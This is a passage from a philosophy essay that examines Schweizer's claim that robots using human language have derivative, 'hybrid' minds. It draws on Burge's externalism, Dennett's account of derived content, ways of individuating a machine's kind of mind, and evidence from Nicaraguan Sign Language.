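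The move from step 2 to step 3 is too quick. Generations of people in and around Britain made English, and Finns had almost no part in it. If mentality belongs to whoever made the medium, an English speaker's mentality should belong to the English-speaking community, and a Finn who moves to Manchester should be in the same position as the robot. Schweizer doesn't want this result. He says a French student of English raises no difficulty, because she belongs to the same cognitive type as the English. But she shares with the people who made English the ability to make a language, since people like her made French and could have made English. The argument is therefore better if it concerns the ability to create a sociolinguistic medium, whoever created the one a speaker happens to use. Schweizer himself usually states the requirement in terms of what a type is capable of.

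In *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, Schweizer gives the example of Robbie, a robot whose body and software engineers have designed from scratch. Robbie lifts a leg unusually high to step over a fallen log. When someone asks why, it answers that it saw the log and did not want to trip. To take this as Robbie's reason, we have to credit it with a belief and a desire whose contents come from English. Schweizer says those contents are "no more artificial than yours or mine", and he calls the English-speaking robot a hybrid, or "a cognitive mongrel". A fully artificial mind, he adds, would require a "Planet of the Robots", where machines that nobody had programmed with a human language developed a language of their own.

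But whether a mind is fully artificial is a different question from whether it is on a par with human minds. A human baby adopted by Martians and brought up in their language would get her concepts from Martian practice. She would be as much a hybrid as Robbie, yet nobody would say that her mind was less than human. So if Robbie falls short, it must be because Robbie's kind lacks an ability that humans have, not because Robbie borrowed a language.

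### A network that could not have invented what it uses

Schweizer's second argument concerns this ability directly and does not depend on externalism. He borrows Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's theory that people think in an inner system of symbols, the Language of Thought. These symbols combine according to rules, as words do in sentences. A person can therefore form any number of new thoughts, and anyone who can think that the cook annoyed the waiter can also think that the waiter annoyed the cook.

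Suppose this is true of people, and that engineers build an artificial neural network that works differently but can learn English from us and pass the Total Turing Test. Suppose also that networks of this kind could never have produced a language with such a structure by themselves. Each network does as well as a person on the test, but only because people had already supplied the language. Schweizer concludes that the network's capabilities are not fully equivalent to ours.

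This follows almost immediately, because Schweizer has stipulated that people can do something the networks cannot. His more useful point is that the Total Turing Test would not detect the difference. It is less clear that such a network is possible. A machine that could do everything English speakers do would have to coin words, understand words coined by others and explain to a child why a sentence is wrong, and these abilities seem to be a good part of what creating a language requires. Still, someone can sight-read any piano score and be unable to compose, so Schweizer can reasonably treat such a network as possible.

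In 2012, a neural network that could hold an adult conversation was imaginary, and now such networks pass for people. According to Millière (2026), philosophers still disagree about whether the networks' success reflects humanlike linguistic abilities or shallow pattern matching, partly because they disagree about what language and cognition are. The existence of these networks therefore doesn't settle whether Schweizer's network could exist.

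He offers chess as a simpler case. We can take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in a person and still deny that a chess program is intelligent, however often it wins. People developed the practice of playing games, invented chess and then designed the program that beats them at it, whereas the program's type of procedure could have done none of these things.

No living grandmaster did any of it either, so Schweizer has to credit the grandmaster with the achievements of humans as a kind. The comparison is also unfair because a traditional chess program can only play chess, while the grandmaster can also order lunch and discuss the news. This difference alone would make most people reluctant to call the program intelligent. A better comparison would be with a machine that could do all these things and also devise a new board game with workable rules. Schweizer could reply that the machine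 had learned from people what a game is, so it had invented a game but not the practice of playing games, but the same is true of every human game designer alive today.

Schweizer also imagines Martians who have developed their own language and culture. Their kind has already done what he asks of machines, so the requirement does not favour our species. A Martian could learn a good deal of English at home, as the French student does, and after some time on Earth could understand it as we do. Schweizer thinks this explains why the aliens of science fiction seem more convincing as minds than robots that behave just like us.

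They may also seem more convincing because nobody built them to impress us. As Schweizer points out, a robot's designers know in advance what sort of society it will enter and can tailor it to fit, so a "computational puppet" might pass. Segersven and Henttonen similarly say of their Finnish trial that the results of Turing Tests "are not properties of models alone". This worry is about evidence, as *The Truly Total Turing Test* (Schweizer, 1998) was, and it does not show that a mind needs a language of its own kind's making.

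If we learned that the Martians had acquired their language from Venusian visitors a million years ago, and had run their courts, hospitals and restaurants in it ever since, hardly anyone would start to doubt that they had minds like ours. So our confidence that they have such minds doesn't seem to depend on their having made the language.

### What Schweizer claims about the café robot

Schweizer makes two claims at the end of his 2012 paper, and only the first concerns meaning. The first is that a robot that passed the Total Turing Test without any grounding in a real community and a physical environment would not have genuine mental states. The second is that a robot with this grounding, for example because it had learned English among English speakers, would still not have shown intelligence "on a par with humans", because its kind might be incapable of producing the language it relies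 on. He does not claim that a robot's words must be meaningless because people made the language.

The café robot has the grounding, so Schweizer can agree that its word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and that it took the burger off the grill because it believed the burger was burning. He objects that its success is no evidence of what its kind could do alone, and that if its kind could not have produced a language like the one it uses, its mentality is derivative and so not on a par with ours.

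Schweizer does not always distinguish these complaints. If an untested kind turns out to have the ability, and parity depends on the ability, then the café robot was on a par with us all along. Yet he also writes that for the robot to count as a genuine artificial mind, its type would have to "demonstrate" the capacity. It would be strange if a demonstration could change what an individual robot is. If a population of similar robots created a language on a remote island, the café robot's mind would not improve as a result. The own-kind requirement is more plausible if parity depends on the ability and a demonstration is only how we would find out about it.

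### Does it matter who made the language?

The argument is weak where it moves from dependence on a community to dependence on whoever created the community's language. When Burge describes the second arthritis patient, he changes only how the people around the patient use the word, and he says nothing about who coined it.

We can also reverse the thought experiment by keeping the word's usage fixed and changing its origin. Suppose historians discover that the Greeks learned the word "arthritis", and everything else they knew about joints, from a Martian doctor. Rheumatologists go on using the word only for inflammation of the joints. The patient still believes, wrongly, that he has arthritis in his thigh, so the discovery would not change what he believes.

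Schweizer might answer that origins do matter for proper names, because a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to. His own example of Madagascar casts doubt on this. Gareth Evans had used the same example to challenge Kripke's account. The name once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it as the name of the island. He meant to use it as others did, so an unbroken chain of use connects the mainland to us, yet we now refer to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century.

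Philosophers have long treated the case as a serious challenge to causal theories of names. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson defends the causal theory by treating each use of a name as an event, some of whose features become clear only in retrospect. The dispute is about which place the causal chain leads back to, and it doesn't depend on Marco Polo's being human.

Schweizer's best reply is to put more weight on sustaining a language than on originating it. People sustain a language partly by deciding how its words apply to new cases. When someone starts selling a patty made from peas, people have to decide whether it is a hamburger. When doctors discover a new disease, they have to decide whether an existing word covers it, and someone has to train the next generation of doctors. If people do all of this and the robots only copy the results, the robots depend on people in a way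 that people do not depend on them. Burge's argument is about present practice, so it gives us a reason to ask who keeps the practice going. Schweizer adds that people use language through the same cognitive processes that created it. On this view, the ability to originate a language is one that people still exercise every day.

This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker requirement than Schweizer's. Suppose robots learned English from us and then lived by themselves for three hundred years, settling new cases, training robot doctors and correcting one another's mistakes. They would be sustaining a sociolinguistic medium even if they could not have created one from nothing. Schweizer can say that people and robots might differ in their ability to create one, but then he has to explain why that ability matters when the robots no longer need us.

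Humans could also come to depend on machines. If hospitals relied on machines to diagnose arthritis, people would defer to the machines, and human beliefs about arthritis would depend partly on a practice that machines sustained. Few people would conclude that human minds had become inferior to what they were before.

### Does a kind's ability affect what its members think?

The argument would have another weakness even if origins did matter. Suppose the café employs two robots, one of a kind that could have created a language and one of a kind that could not, like Schweizer's neural network. They have worked together for ten years, heard the same corrections and served the same customers. Both see smoke coming from the grill and come to believe that a hamburger is burning.

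Nothing in social externalism suggests that the two robots' beliefs differ in content. Both robots have the same history with hamburgers, and the town's usage is the same for both. The first kind has an ability that the second lacks, but neither robot is using it.

The difficulty is sharper in a human case. Suppose a woman with a rare brain condition learned English at the usual age, runs the café and argues about politics, but a group of people with her condition could never have started a language. If she has parity because people with different brains could have started one, it is hard to see why a robot with exactly her abilities should not have it too. If her condition puts her in a cognitive type of her own, she fails the own-kind requirement, and Schweizer would have to say that her mind falls short of the human standard.

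His best reply is that parity concerns more than what a mind currently contains. Two cooks may make equally good soup from the same recipe, but if only one of them could have invented it, that one is the more able cook. Schweizer says he wants to compare "total capabilities", and the ability to create a language is surely among the more impressive human abilities. It would also affect how individuals behaved in other circumstances. If robots of the first kind found themselves together without a language, each of them would try out signals, copy the ones that worked and gradually make them more regular, whereas robots of the second kind would make no progress towards a language.

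This seems to me—or at least to anyone who accepts the comparison with the cooks—

to be a sound reply, but it reverses Schweizer's order of explanation. He holds that the capacities of the type are "conceptually prior" to those of its members. On this reply the individual's abilities come first. We need to watch a population only because nobody can show alone that they are able to create a language with others.

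The reply also gives a more sensible account of the woman. She lacks an ability that most people have, but her beliefs are as good as anyone's. The same would be true of the second robot. Whether we call this parity depends on how heavily we weigh this one ability against everything else the robot can do, which externalism does not settle.

### What counts as a kind of mind

To apply the own-kind requirement, we also have to know which machines belong to the café robot's kind. In his paper on hybrid minds, Schweizer lists three things as essential to human mental identity: the structure of our internal processing, our conscious experience, and the content of our beliefs and desires. He calls the first "a defining characteristic of the human cognitive type".

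Schweizer imagines that scientists discover the program the human brain runs and install it in a robot with a silicon brain. Because he thinks experience depends on the hardware, he thinks the robot's conscious experience would differ from ours. But if processing structure defines the type, the robot belongs to the human type, and its kind invented English. It would therefore meet the own-kind requirement as soon as it was built. Robbie behaves just as well but runs a different program, so it would have to wait for a test of other robots like it.

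For current machines, the type has at least four candidates. One is the architecture, which is the general design of the network. Another is the trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. A third is the model family, the series of models that a company releases under one name. The last is the whole system, including any notes, software tools or robot body the model uses.

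Suppose the café robot runs a language model and shares a file of notes with other robots. Suppose also that its makers run four trials, and in each they prevent a population of machines from using any human language.

| What the type is | Machines in the trial | What they produce | Does the café robot's type pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | New networks of the same design, trained without human text | A few alarm calls | No |
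| Trained weights | Copies of the robot's model, without notes | Words that they lose after each conversation | No |
| Model family | The company's next model, without notes | A language with grammar | Yes |
| Whole system | Copies of the robot's model, with shared notes | A language with grammar | Yes |

The robot and the facts about all the machines are the same in every row, so only the choice of type changes the verdict. Schweizer could also refuse to count the two successes, because those machines had already learned from human text how languages work.

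None of the four is satisfactory by itself. Architecture is too broad, since networks with the same general design can predict sentences or protein shapes, depending on their training. Trained weights are too narrow, because every small update would create a new kind of mind, much as if each adult's brain were a separate kind after a lifetime of learning. A family name is unreliable, because a company can give the same one to very different models. The whole system is more attractive, since people also rely on notes and tools, but it is hard to know where the system ends. English is one of the robot's tools, and the people who correct its English are part of what makes it work. If the system includes those people, it can certainly create a language, because people already have.

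It is also unclear what the individual members of a machine kind are. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which thing associated with a language model would be the mind, if there is one. Candidates include the model and the hardware running it, though one conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Of the earlier proposals, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. David Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the service switches to another model halfway through.

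Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also carries forward a great deal of its earlier internal processing. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st fragment of text draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. They also take seriously two views on which a mind depends partly on the persona the model adopts, and suggest that language models may host "minds of multiple kinds".

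The choice matters to Schweizer because he wants to test a community. A thousand copies of one model in conversation could be a community of a thousand if each virtual instance is an individual, but if the model is the individual, they are one individual talking to itself. Any language they created would then be the work of a single mind, and the comparison with human history would fail.

### Were the first speakers our kind?

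Similar problems arise for humans, because the people who first created language had grown up without one. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, compared 15 genetic studies and estimated that the first lasting division in our species was about 135,000 years ago. Every population descended from that division has full language, so they infer that the ability existed before it. They think that earlier members of our species had no language but already had "language-ready" brains. This would fit Schweizer's argument, since people before language would have belonged to our type and had an ability they had not yet used. But the estimate is only the latest date by which the ability must have existed, and we cannot infer from it when anyone began to speak.

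Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that our ancestors had something like modern language before they and the Neandertals separated about half a million years ago. In that case, our species inherited language from an earlier one. If a cognitive type is a species, then we too use a medium that another type created, and the existence of human languages does not show that our own type could have created one. Schweizer could reply that our ancestors' minds were similar enough to ours to count as the same type. He would then need to say how much similarity is required, and a robot might meet that standard too.

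Heyes (2018) raises a different difficulty in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, arguing that culture, not genetic change, shaped the mental mechanisms people use for language. If so, adults who lived before language had the same genes as we do but processed information differently. By Schweizer's criterion, they would belong to another cognitive type, and the processes that created language would not be the ones we use to speak it. *The interaction engine* takes an intermediate view. It describes many biological adaptations for language, such as hearing tuned to the range of speech, but attributes most of the complexity of languages to cultural evolution.

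Schweizer can avoid these difficulties if he identifies a type by what its members have before they learn a language, including their ways of learning, rather than by how they think afterwards. A baby born today and one born before language could then belong to the same type even if Heyes is right. Consistency requires treating machines the same way. The café robot's type would be its architecture and learning procedure, not its knowledge of English. If that procedure consisted only of predicting text that people had written, a population of such machines could not begin to create a language, because there would be no text to predict. Machines that also learned by trying things out with one another could at least begin to create one.

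## Whether content taken from human language is second-hand

Schweizer's criticism of the café robot concerns both its abilities and where the content of its beliefs comes from. Schweizer writes that if a machine's kind cannot create and sustain a sociolinguistic medium, any beliefs we ascribe to the machine are "inescapably derivative". Philosophers already used that word to distinguish the sentences in a book from a person's thoughts.

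### Borrowed meaning

A shopping list that reads "buns, onions, beef" is about food only because people use those marks to stand for food. The list has derived content, which is content that a state or symbol has only because some other mind or practice gives it. The shopper's thoughts were also about food when she wrote the list, but nobody had to interpret them to make them so. Many philosophers conclude that thoughts have original content, which does not come from anything else.

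*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) describes how critics of artificial intelligence use this distinction to argue that a computer's symbols, like smoke signals or writing, mean only what people take them to mean. On this view, a machine might behave perfectly and still understand nothing. Haugeland compared this to the claim that a drink made from coal tar would not be wine, whatever it tasted like.

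Haugeland doubted that the objection worked against a perfect robot. One reason we don't credit a book with opinions is that it pays no attention to its own sentences. A robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and revised them when the evidence contradicted them would seem to have opinions of its own. Haugeland argued that unless original content is a gift from God, it must depend on a thing's structure and on how it tends to deal with its surroundings, and it is hard to see what this robot would lack in either respect.

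His point is clearer if we consider what happens when people change what something means. A family can agree that a red magnet on the fridge means "buy milk", and if they decide next week that it means "feed the cat", then it does. Suppose the café's owner decides that the state the robot enters when it sees a burning hamburger now means that it is Tuesday. The robot still takes the hamburger off the grill and tells the cook that it was burning, so the owner's decision hasn't changed what the robot believes.

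Searle thinks original content belongs to brains. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he holds that words get their meaning from the more basic ability of the mind or brain to be about things. Schweizer can't simply adopt this account. He follows Burge in holding that what a person believes depends partly on a public language, which would mean that thoughts also get some of their content from words.

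Some philosophers therefore locate original content in social linguistic practices. Beasley, in *Pragmatism About Content Through Pluralism About Intentionality*, cites Brandom and a later paper by Haugeland for this view. On this view, the café's customers don't have original content by themselves, and neither does its robot. The customers can think about hamburgers because they take part in a shared practice, and the robot can do so in the same way if it really does take part.

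### A mind that is part human

Schweizer concludes that Robbie, the robot that stepped over a log, has a part-human mind. This conclusion depends on treating a mind's processing, experience and content as separate ingredients, and he asks where each comes from. The table applies his answers to a person, two robots that live among people, and a robot from his Planet of the Robots.

| Mind | Internal processing | Conscious experience | Language that supplies content |
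|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Human | Human | Human |
| A robot running the human brain's program | Human | Artificial | Human |
| Robbie | Artificial | Artificial, if any | Human |
| A robot from the Planet of the Robots | Artificial | Artificial, if any | Artificial |

Schweizer compares Robbie to machines that combine living cells with electronic parts. Robbie contains no living tissue, but Schweizer counts English as an "organic" component because the language evolved among biological creatures.

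Calling a mind a hybrid describes where its content came from. It doesn't rank the mind, as the example of the human baby brought up by Martians showed. Anyone who claims the content is second-hand needs a further argument.

Schweizer treats conscious experience separately and ties it to the hardware. He argues that a program is abstract and that its steps take no time until something physical runs them. The same steps would take far longer on a Victorian machine made of gears than on a modern computer. Seeing a red dot on a screen, by contrast, lasts a measurable time. He infers that the experience must come from the physical machinery, so a robot running our program would probably have experiences unlike ours. It would have no hormones to affect its moods, for example, and it wouldn't see the yellow spots people see after rubbing their eyes.

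This argument moves too quickly from the program to the act of running it. A song has no fixed duration until someone performs it, but a pianist and a violinist can both perform the same song. Similarly, someone who thinks experience depends on the program can say it belongs to the running of the program. Schweizer could answer that a piano and a violin still sound different, and he acknowledges that the question is open. The answer doesn't affect the charge about content, because he traces the content of Robbie's belief about the log to English, not to what seeing the log was like.

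### Everyone inherits a language

No living English speaker created English. A six-year-old girl in Manchester learns the words "log", "Tuesday" and "arthritis" from people who learned them from others. When she believes that her grandmother has arthritis, the content of her belief depends on doctors she has never met. If Robbie's content is second-hand because Robbie's language came from others, then hers is second-hand too.

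Schweizer answers that the girl's language came from her own kind. He describes human thought as depending on a community "created and [...] sustained by conspecifics" (members of the same kind). The girl has the same type of mind as the people who made English, and Robbie has a different type. But Schweizer doesn't explain why this kinship should affect what anyone's thoughts are about.

One possible reason is that creatures of the same kind notice the same things. People invented words like "spicy" and "itchy" for creatures with tongues and skin. Robbie may have to ask which curry is spicy, while the girl can taste it, and for such words the robot may always depend on people. But this dependence comes from lacking a sense, not from belonging to a different kind. A man born without a sense of smell has to ask whether the milk smells sour, and a robot with good chemical sensors might not.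 A difference in senses also does little to explain why Robbie's thoughts about logs or Tuesdays should be second-hand.

Another possibility is that English belongs to people as a house belongs to a family, so the girl has inherited it and Robbie is only a guest. People could refuse to talk to Robbie or to listen when it corrected them, just as the owner of a house can ask a guest to leave, and Robbie would then barely be a member of their community. But they could treat a foreigner the same way, and we would blame them for it without concluding that the foreigner's thoughts were second-hand.

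Kinship is also evidence that the girl could help create a language, which Robbie may be unable to do. But this difference in ability doesn't change the content of their beliefs, just as it doesn't for the café's two robots.

### A vending machine in Panama

The symmetry objection puts individual people and robots on the same footing. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) went further and argued that all human content is derived, because it comes from natural selection.

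He begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts its coin detector into a certain state, which we can take to mean "this is a US quarter". A worthless metal disc sometimes puts it into the same state, which counts as a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine want quarters. The detector itself just reacts to features such as size, weight and metal.

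Someone then installs the machine in Panama to accept quarter-balboas. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as quarters, and standard machines can't tell the ones minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. The state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and a US quarter now counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the state has the new meaning from the first coin if the new owner chose the machine for this job. If the machine arrived by accident, he thinks its first response means nothing until someone sees a use for it.

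When Dennett raised the example in a discussion, Fodor called it irrelevant, arguing that artefacts have only derived content. Dennett replied with a much more sophisticated artefact. Suppose a woman wants to see the year 2401 and decides to hibernate until then. She builds a robot to carry and protect her sleeping body. It has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and since she can't guide it, it has to set many of its own goals. Another robot might even talk it into a project that harms her. Fodor's principle implies that this robot never really plans or decides anything, because she built it to serve her purposes.

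The biologist Richard Dawkins describes people and other organisms as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues from this that if the robot's content is derived because it exists to protect the woman, ours is also derived, because we exist to preserve our genes. The robot can ignore what is good for the woman, just as we can ignore what is good for our genes.

Dennett recognises that the comparison has a weak point, since the woman had thoughts about what her robot should do, while natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He answers that selection still favours features for particular reasons. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. But even if he is right, selection had no thoughts about blood that a heart or a brain could borrow. Someone can reasonably say that human content is original because it arose from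 something that had no content of its own.

The comparison works better against the idea that a product can't have thoughts of its own because it was designed for a purpose. A couple may have a daughter because they want someone to take over the café, but her thoughts about the café are still hers, even if she does take it over. Engineers control a robot's design much more closely than parents control a child's, but if the robot later learns from its surroundings and revises its goals, it is hard to see why the engineers' plans should be the only source of its content.

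The philosopher Fred Dretske accepted something like this, telling Dennett that an artefact could not have original content when it was created but might acquire it by learning. This is close to Schweizer's view of the newly built robot. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of training, when Dretske's account says the meaning of an internal state becomes fixed. Dennett agreed with Fodor, and added that if learning can give a state content within one lifetime, natural selection can do so over many generations.

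Dennett also concludes that there may be no exact fact about what a thought means, which Schweizer would find harder to accept. He imagines people who use "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that "glug" too. Dennett thinks nothing settles whether they are mistaken. If he is right, no hidden fact could make a walker's belief about a log original and Robbie's derivative. We could ask only how well each belief explains the step over the log, and both explain it equally well.

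Dennett treats Burge's conclusion about the arthritis patient as a special case of what happens to the vending machine, because in both cases surroundings help determine what an internal state means. But the patient accepts the doctor's correction and begins to think differently about his thigh, while the vending machine cannot understand an explanation that it has moved to Panama. The café robot is like the patient, since it can remember what the cook told it about fish patties and act on it. Both can be held to a standard they recognise, whereas the vending machine's owner decides what its state means.

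### A foundling, an immigrant and a world without people

Suppose the human baby adopted by Martians is called Mira and never meets another human. In her town, Martians use the word "vesh" only for stiffness caused by cold. Mira falls on a warm day, and when her knee stiffens she tells her doctor that she has vesh. The doctor corrects her, and she accepts the correction. In the next town the word covers stiffness of every kind, so if Mira had grown up there, she would have had a different belief, and it would have been true.

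Burge's argument applies to Mira in the usual way, but the community that helps determine what she believes is Martian. If content is second-hand whenever another kind made the language it comes from, almost everything she thinks is second-hand. Her human ability to create languages may protect her claim to parity, but it doesn't give her beliefs a human source.

Suppose the same family also brings up a robot, with the same lessons and corrections. The robot damages its knee and says it has vesh. It has misunderstood the word in the same way as Mira, and the same doctor corrects them both. It would be arbitrary to say that Mira was wrong about vesh while the robot had only a derivative belief about it. Mira can feel her stiff knee and perhaps the robot can't, but Schweizer's argument about content doesn't depend on that.

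His own example of a Martian who learns English leads to a similar result. Suppose she reads in a Martian textbook that a hamburger is cooked meat in bread. At first she thinks about hamburgers using Martian words for meat and bread. She then moves to Manchester and calls a fish patty a hamburger, and the cook tells her it isn't one. From then on she relies on the people around her to settle what counts as a hamburger, so the content of her belief depends on a practice that humans created.

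Schweizer says that such a Martian has "an authentic understanding of English" and attributes this to her native language, as he does with the French student. Her native language explains how she could begin to learn English from a book. But suppose that after sixty years in Manchester she has forgotten every word of Martian. She runs a restaurant, argues with her suppliers and trains new cooks. If her understanding of English still depended on Martian, she would no longer understand English. It seems much more likely that her years in Manchester are now enough to sustain her understanding, and a robot could have spent the same sixty years there.

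For the last case, suppose that humans die out in 2100 and leave behind robots that speak English, repair one another and build new robots. The next day, the content of the robots' thoughts has hardly changed. When a robot talks about arthritis, the word still means what human doctors decided it means.

Fifty years later, robot mechanics have begun to use "arthritis" for wear in metal joints. After some argument, they agree that a frayed cable does not count. A young robot reports arthritis in a cable, and a mechanic corrects the robot. We can now run Burge's thought experiment on this robot. If the mechanics had always counted frayed cables as arthritis, the robot would have had a different belief. If human doctors in 2026 had used the word differently but the mechanics' practice had turned out the same, the robot would have had the same belief.

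After five hundred years, the robots need a dictionary to read human writing. Their language gradually grew out of English, much as French grew out of Latin, and nobody thinks French speakers' thoughts are second-hand because of where their language came from. Some links to people remain. For example, if the robots still talk about Aristotle, they refer to him because of a name that people gave him, just as we do.

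These robots differ from machines that replay old human conversations. Suppose there is a second planet where loudspeakers repeat recordings from 2100, and the sounds change only because the discs wear out. The recorded words may still refer to things, as the words on Lederman and Mahowald's accidental photocopy do. But their content is second-hand, because no loudspeaker corrects another and nothing that happens on the planet affects that content. People originally supplied the words on both planets, so the difference must lie in what the machines have done with them since.

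### When machines change English

Machines may already be contributing to human language. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that externalists who write about language models usually ask whether the models get meaning from the community of speakers, and rarely ask whether the models' output might change that community's practices. If the content of people's thoughts depends on those practices, such a change could also alter what people think.

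A good deal of public text now comes partly from machines. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that writers used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 models had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. They also estimated that models might have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews submitted to several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. These figures are two years old or more, so the current shares may well be higher.

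Some evidence suggests that language models also affect speech. Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of these models have become more common in unscripted conversation since the release of ChatGPT. Some of these words might have been spreading anyway, but the study also found that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure, which makes it more likely that the models caused some of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI system's suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

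These studies measure which words people choose and how they write, not what the words mean. People could say "hamburger" twice as often without changing what counts as one. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a regular pattern of use from a norm, and they don't claim that a machine's output has any authority by itself. To change what people believe about hamburgers, machines would have to affect the standard people defer to. Chatbots might, for example, keep calling fish patties in buns hamburgers until cooks and dictionary editors adopted the usage. A customer who deferred to the cooks would then have a slightly different belief, partly because of the chatbots. None of the figures shows this has happened to any word.

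If it does happen, children will learn a language that people and machines have both shaped. By Schweizer's reasoning about Robbie, their minds would have an artificial component. That conclusion is harmless if "hybrid" only describes where content comes from. If it also means that the content is second-hand, human thought would become a little more second-hand each time people picked up a new usage from a machine, which is very hard to believe.

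Machines that influence English in this way have still not met Schweizer's requirement. They learned from human writing, and their suggestions last only if people adopt them and keep using them. That a machine can add a word to a language people already speak does not mean it could help start a new language.

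## How people create a language where none was available

Schweizer assumes that people could start a language if they had none. This is hard to check for spoken languages because, as *Constructing Complexity in a Young Sign Language* points out, all of them are thousands of years old or descend from older ones. Even creoles, the young languages that develop where speakers of different languages meet, take much of their vocabulary from those languages. Deaf people provide better evidence, because they have sometimes created sign languages where they could not hear the local language and nobody used a signed one.

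### One deaf child in a hearing family

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow studied such children who could not hear speech and had never met a signer, and found that they make up gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call these gesture systems homesign.

Young homesigners act out what people do, but *Creating a communication system from scratch* notes that they often prefer to point. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* describes how their gestures get their meanings through trial and error. The child tries a gesture, and the family has to work out what it means. If they get it wrong, the child may change the gesture or give it up. Over time, the child builds up a large stock of separate gestures, each with its own meaning.

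Some of these systems also have a kind of grammar. Researchers have found regular patterns in how adult homesigners form and combine gestures, including something like the subject of a sentence. Recent work suggests that children can also create structure like that of speech sounds. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) compared the pointing finger and the flat hand in deaf children's homesigns with the same handshapes in their hearing mothers' gestures. They concluded that homesigners can, without an adult model, create handshapes that fall into distinct categories, much as "b" and "p" do in English.

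Homesign lacks a community that shares it. Hearing relatives understand only part of the system, and they use the gestures with the deaf person but never with one another. In Nicaragua, homesign systems varied widely between individuals, and some were much more complex than others. A homesigner with a gesture for a sore leg has no wider group of users, and no doctor, to settle which ailments the gesture covers.

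### A school in Managua

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other, according to *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004). Most stayed at home, and the few who went to school rarely saw their classmates outside school. No sign language developed, and deaf Nicaraguans over the age of 45 still had none in 2004.

An enlarged school for special education opened in Managua, the capital, in 1977, and a vocational school followed in 1981. Senghas and colleagues counted about 50 deaf pupils at first and over 200 by 1981. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* dates the first school to 1974 and reports only 125 deaf pupils there in 1981, perhaps because that figure leaves out the vocational school. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the pupils began to develop a system of gestures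 for talking to each other. They also met outside school, and by the mid-1980s deaf teenagers were getting together regularly at weekends.

The first pupils had been homesigners. Later pupils learned from them, and each new group of children changed what it learned. The result is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which had about 800 deaf signers by 2004.

Researchers divide the signers into cohorts by the year they joined. Changes in the grammar usually begin among children and spread to younger learners, but adults don't pick them up, so older signers still sign much as they did when they were young. Researchers can therefore study the language's history by comparing signers of different ages.

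One change concerns how signers keep track of people in a story. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* gives the example of a story in which one man walks and another eats. If the signer just acts out both men, viewers may think one man is doing both. The signer can prevent this by assigning each man a different place in front of the body. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, compared how two cohorts used space in their signing and found that the regular patterns had come from the youngest children.

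### Rolling down a hill

When a ball rolls down a hill, it rolls and descends at the same time. English speakers use one word for the manner of movement ("rolling") and another for the path ("down"). A gesture can show both at once, for example with a hand that circles as it drops.

In the 2004 study, Senghas and colleagues asked 30 deaf signers to watch a cartoon and tell the story to another signer. Ten had joined the signing community before 1984, ten between 1984 and 1993, and ten after 1993. All had begun signing by the age of six. Ten hearing Nicaraguans told the same story in Spanish, and the researchers analysed only their gestures. For descriptions that included both manner and path, the table gives the average share that used each method. Some descriptions used both methods, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

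| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in separate movements |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort | 38% | 73% |

The first cohort had begun to split events into parts, although the gestures around them never did. The children who came next usually split events this way.

Splitting the event creates ambiguity, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that the ball rolled first and then went down. Ten of the signers, from all three cohorts, sometimes solved this by repeating the first sign, as in "roll descend roll". They could also put such a group inside a larger one, as in "waddle roll descend roll waddle". The hearing speakers' gestures contained nothing like this. A signer who can put one group of signs inside another can produce any number of new sentences from a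 limited stock of signs.

Senghas and colleagues attribute the change to the way children learn. The first cohort had reached adolescence by the mid-1980s and never fully acquired what the younger children added. Some of the splitting may also come from having to communicate with the hands alone. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that hearing adults who gesture while they speak tend to show an object and its path in a single movement, but use a sequence of separate gestures when researchers ask them not to speak. Adults can therefore split events too, at least if they already have a language. But relying on the hands can't easily explain the difference between the cohorts, since the first cohort also had to do so and split events only about a third as often as the second.

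These findings support Schweizer's decision to look at populations. No homesigner created Nicaraguan Sign Language alone, and the children who followed the first cohort developed much of it. The findings also complicate his idea of an ability that belongs to the human type. If the ability depends largely on how children learn, a trial of only human adults could underestimate what humans can do.

### A village where many people are deaf

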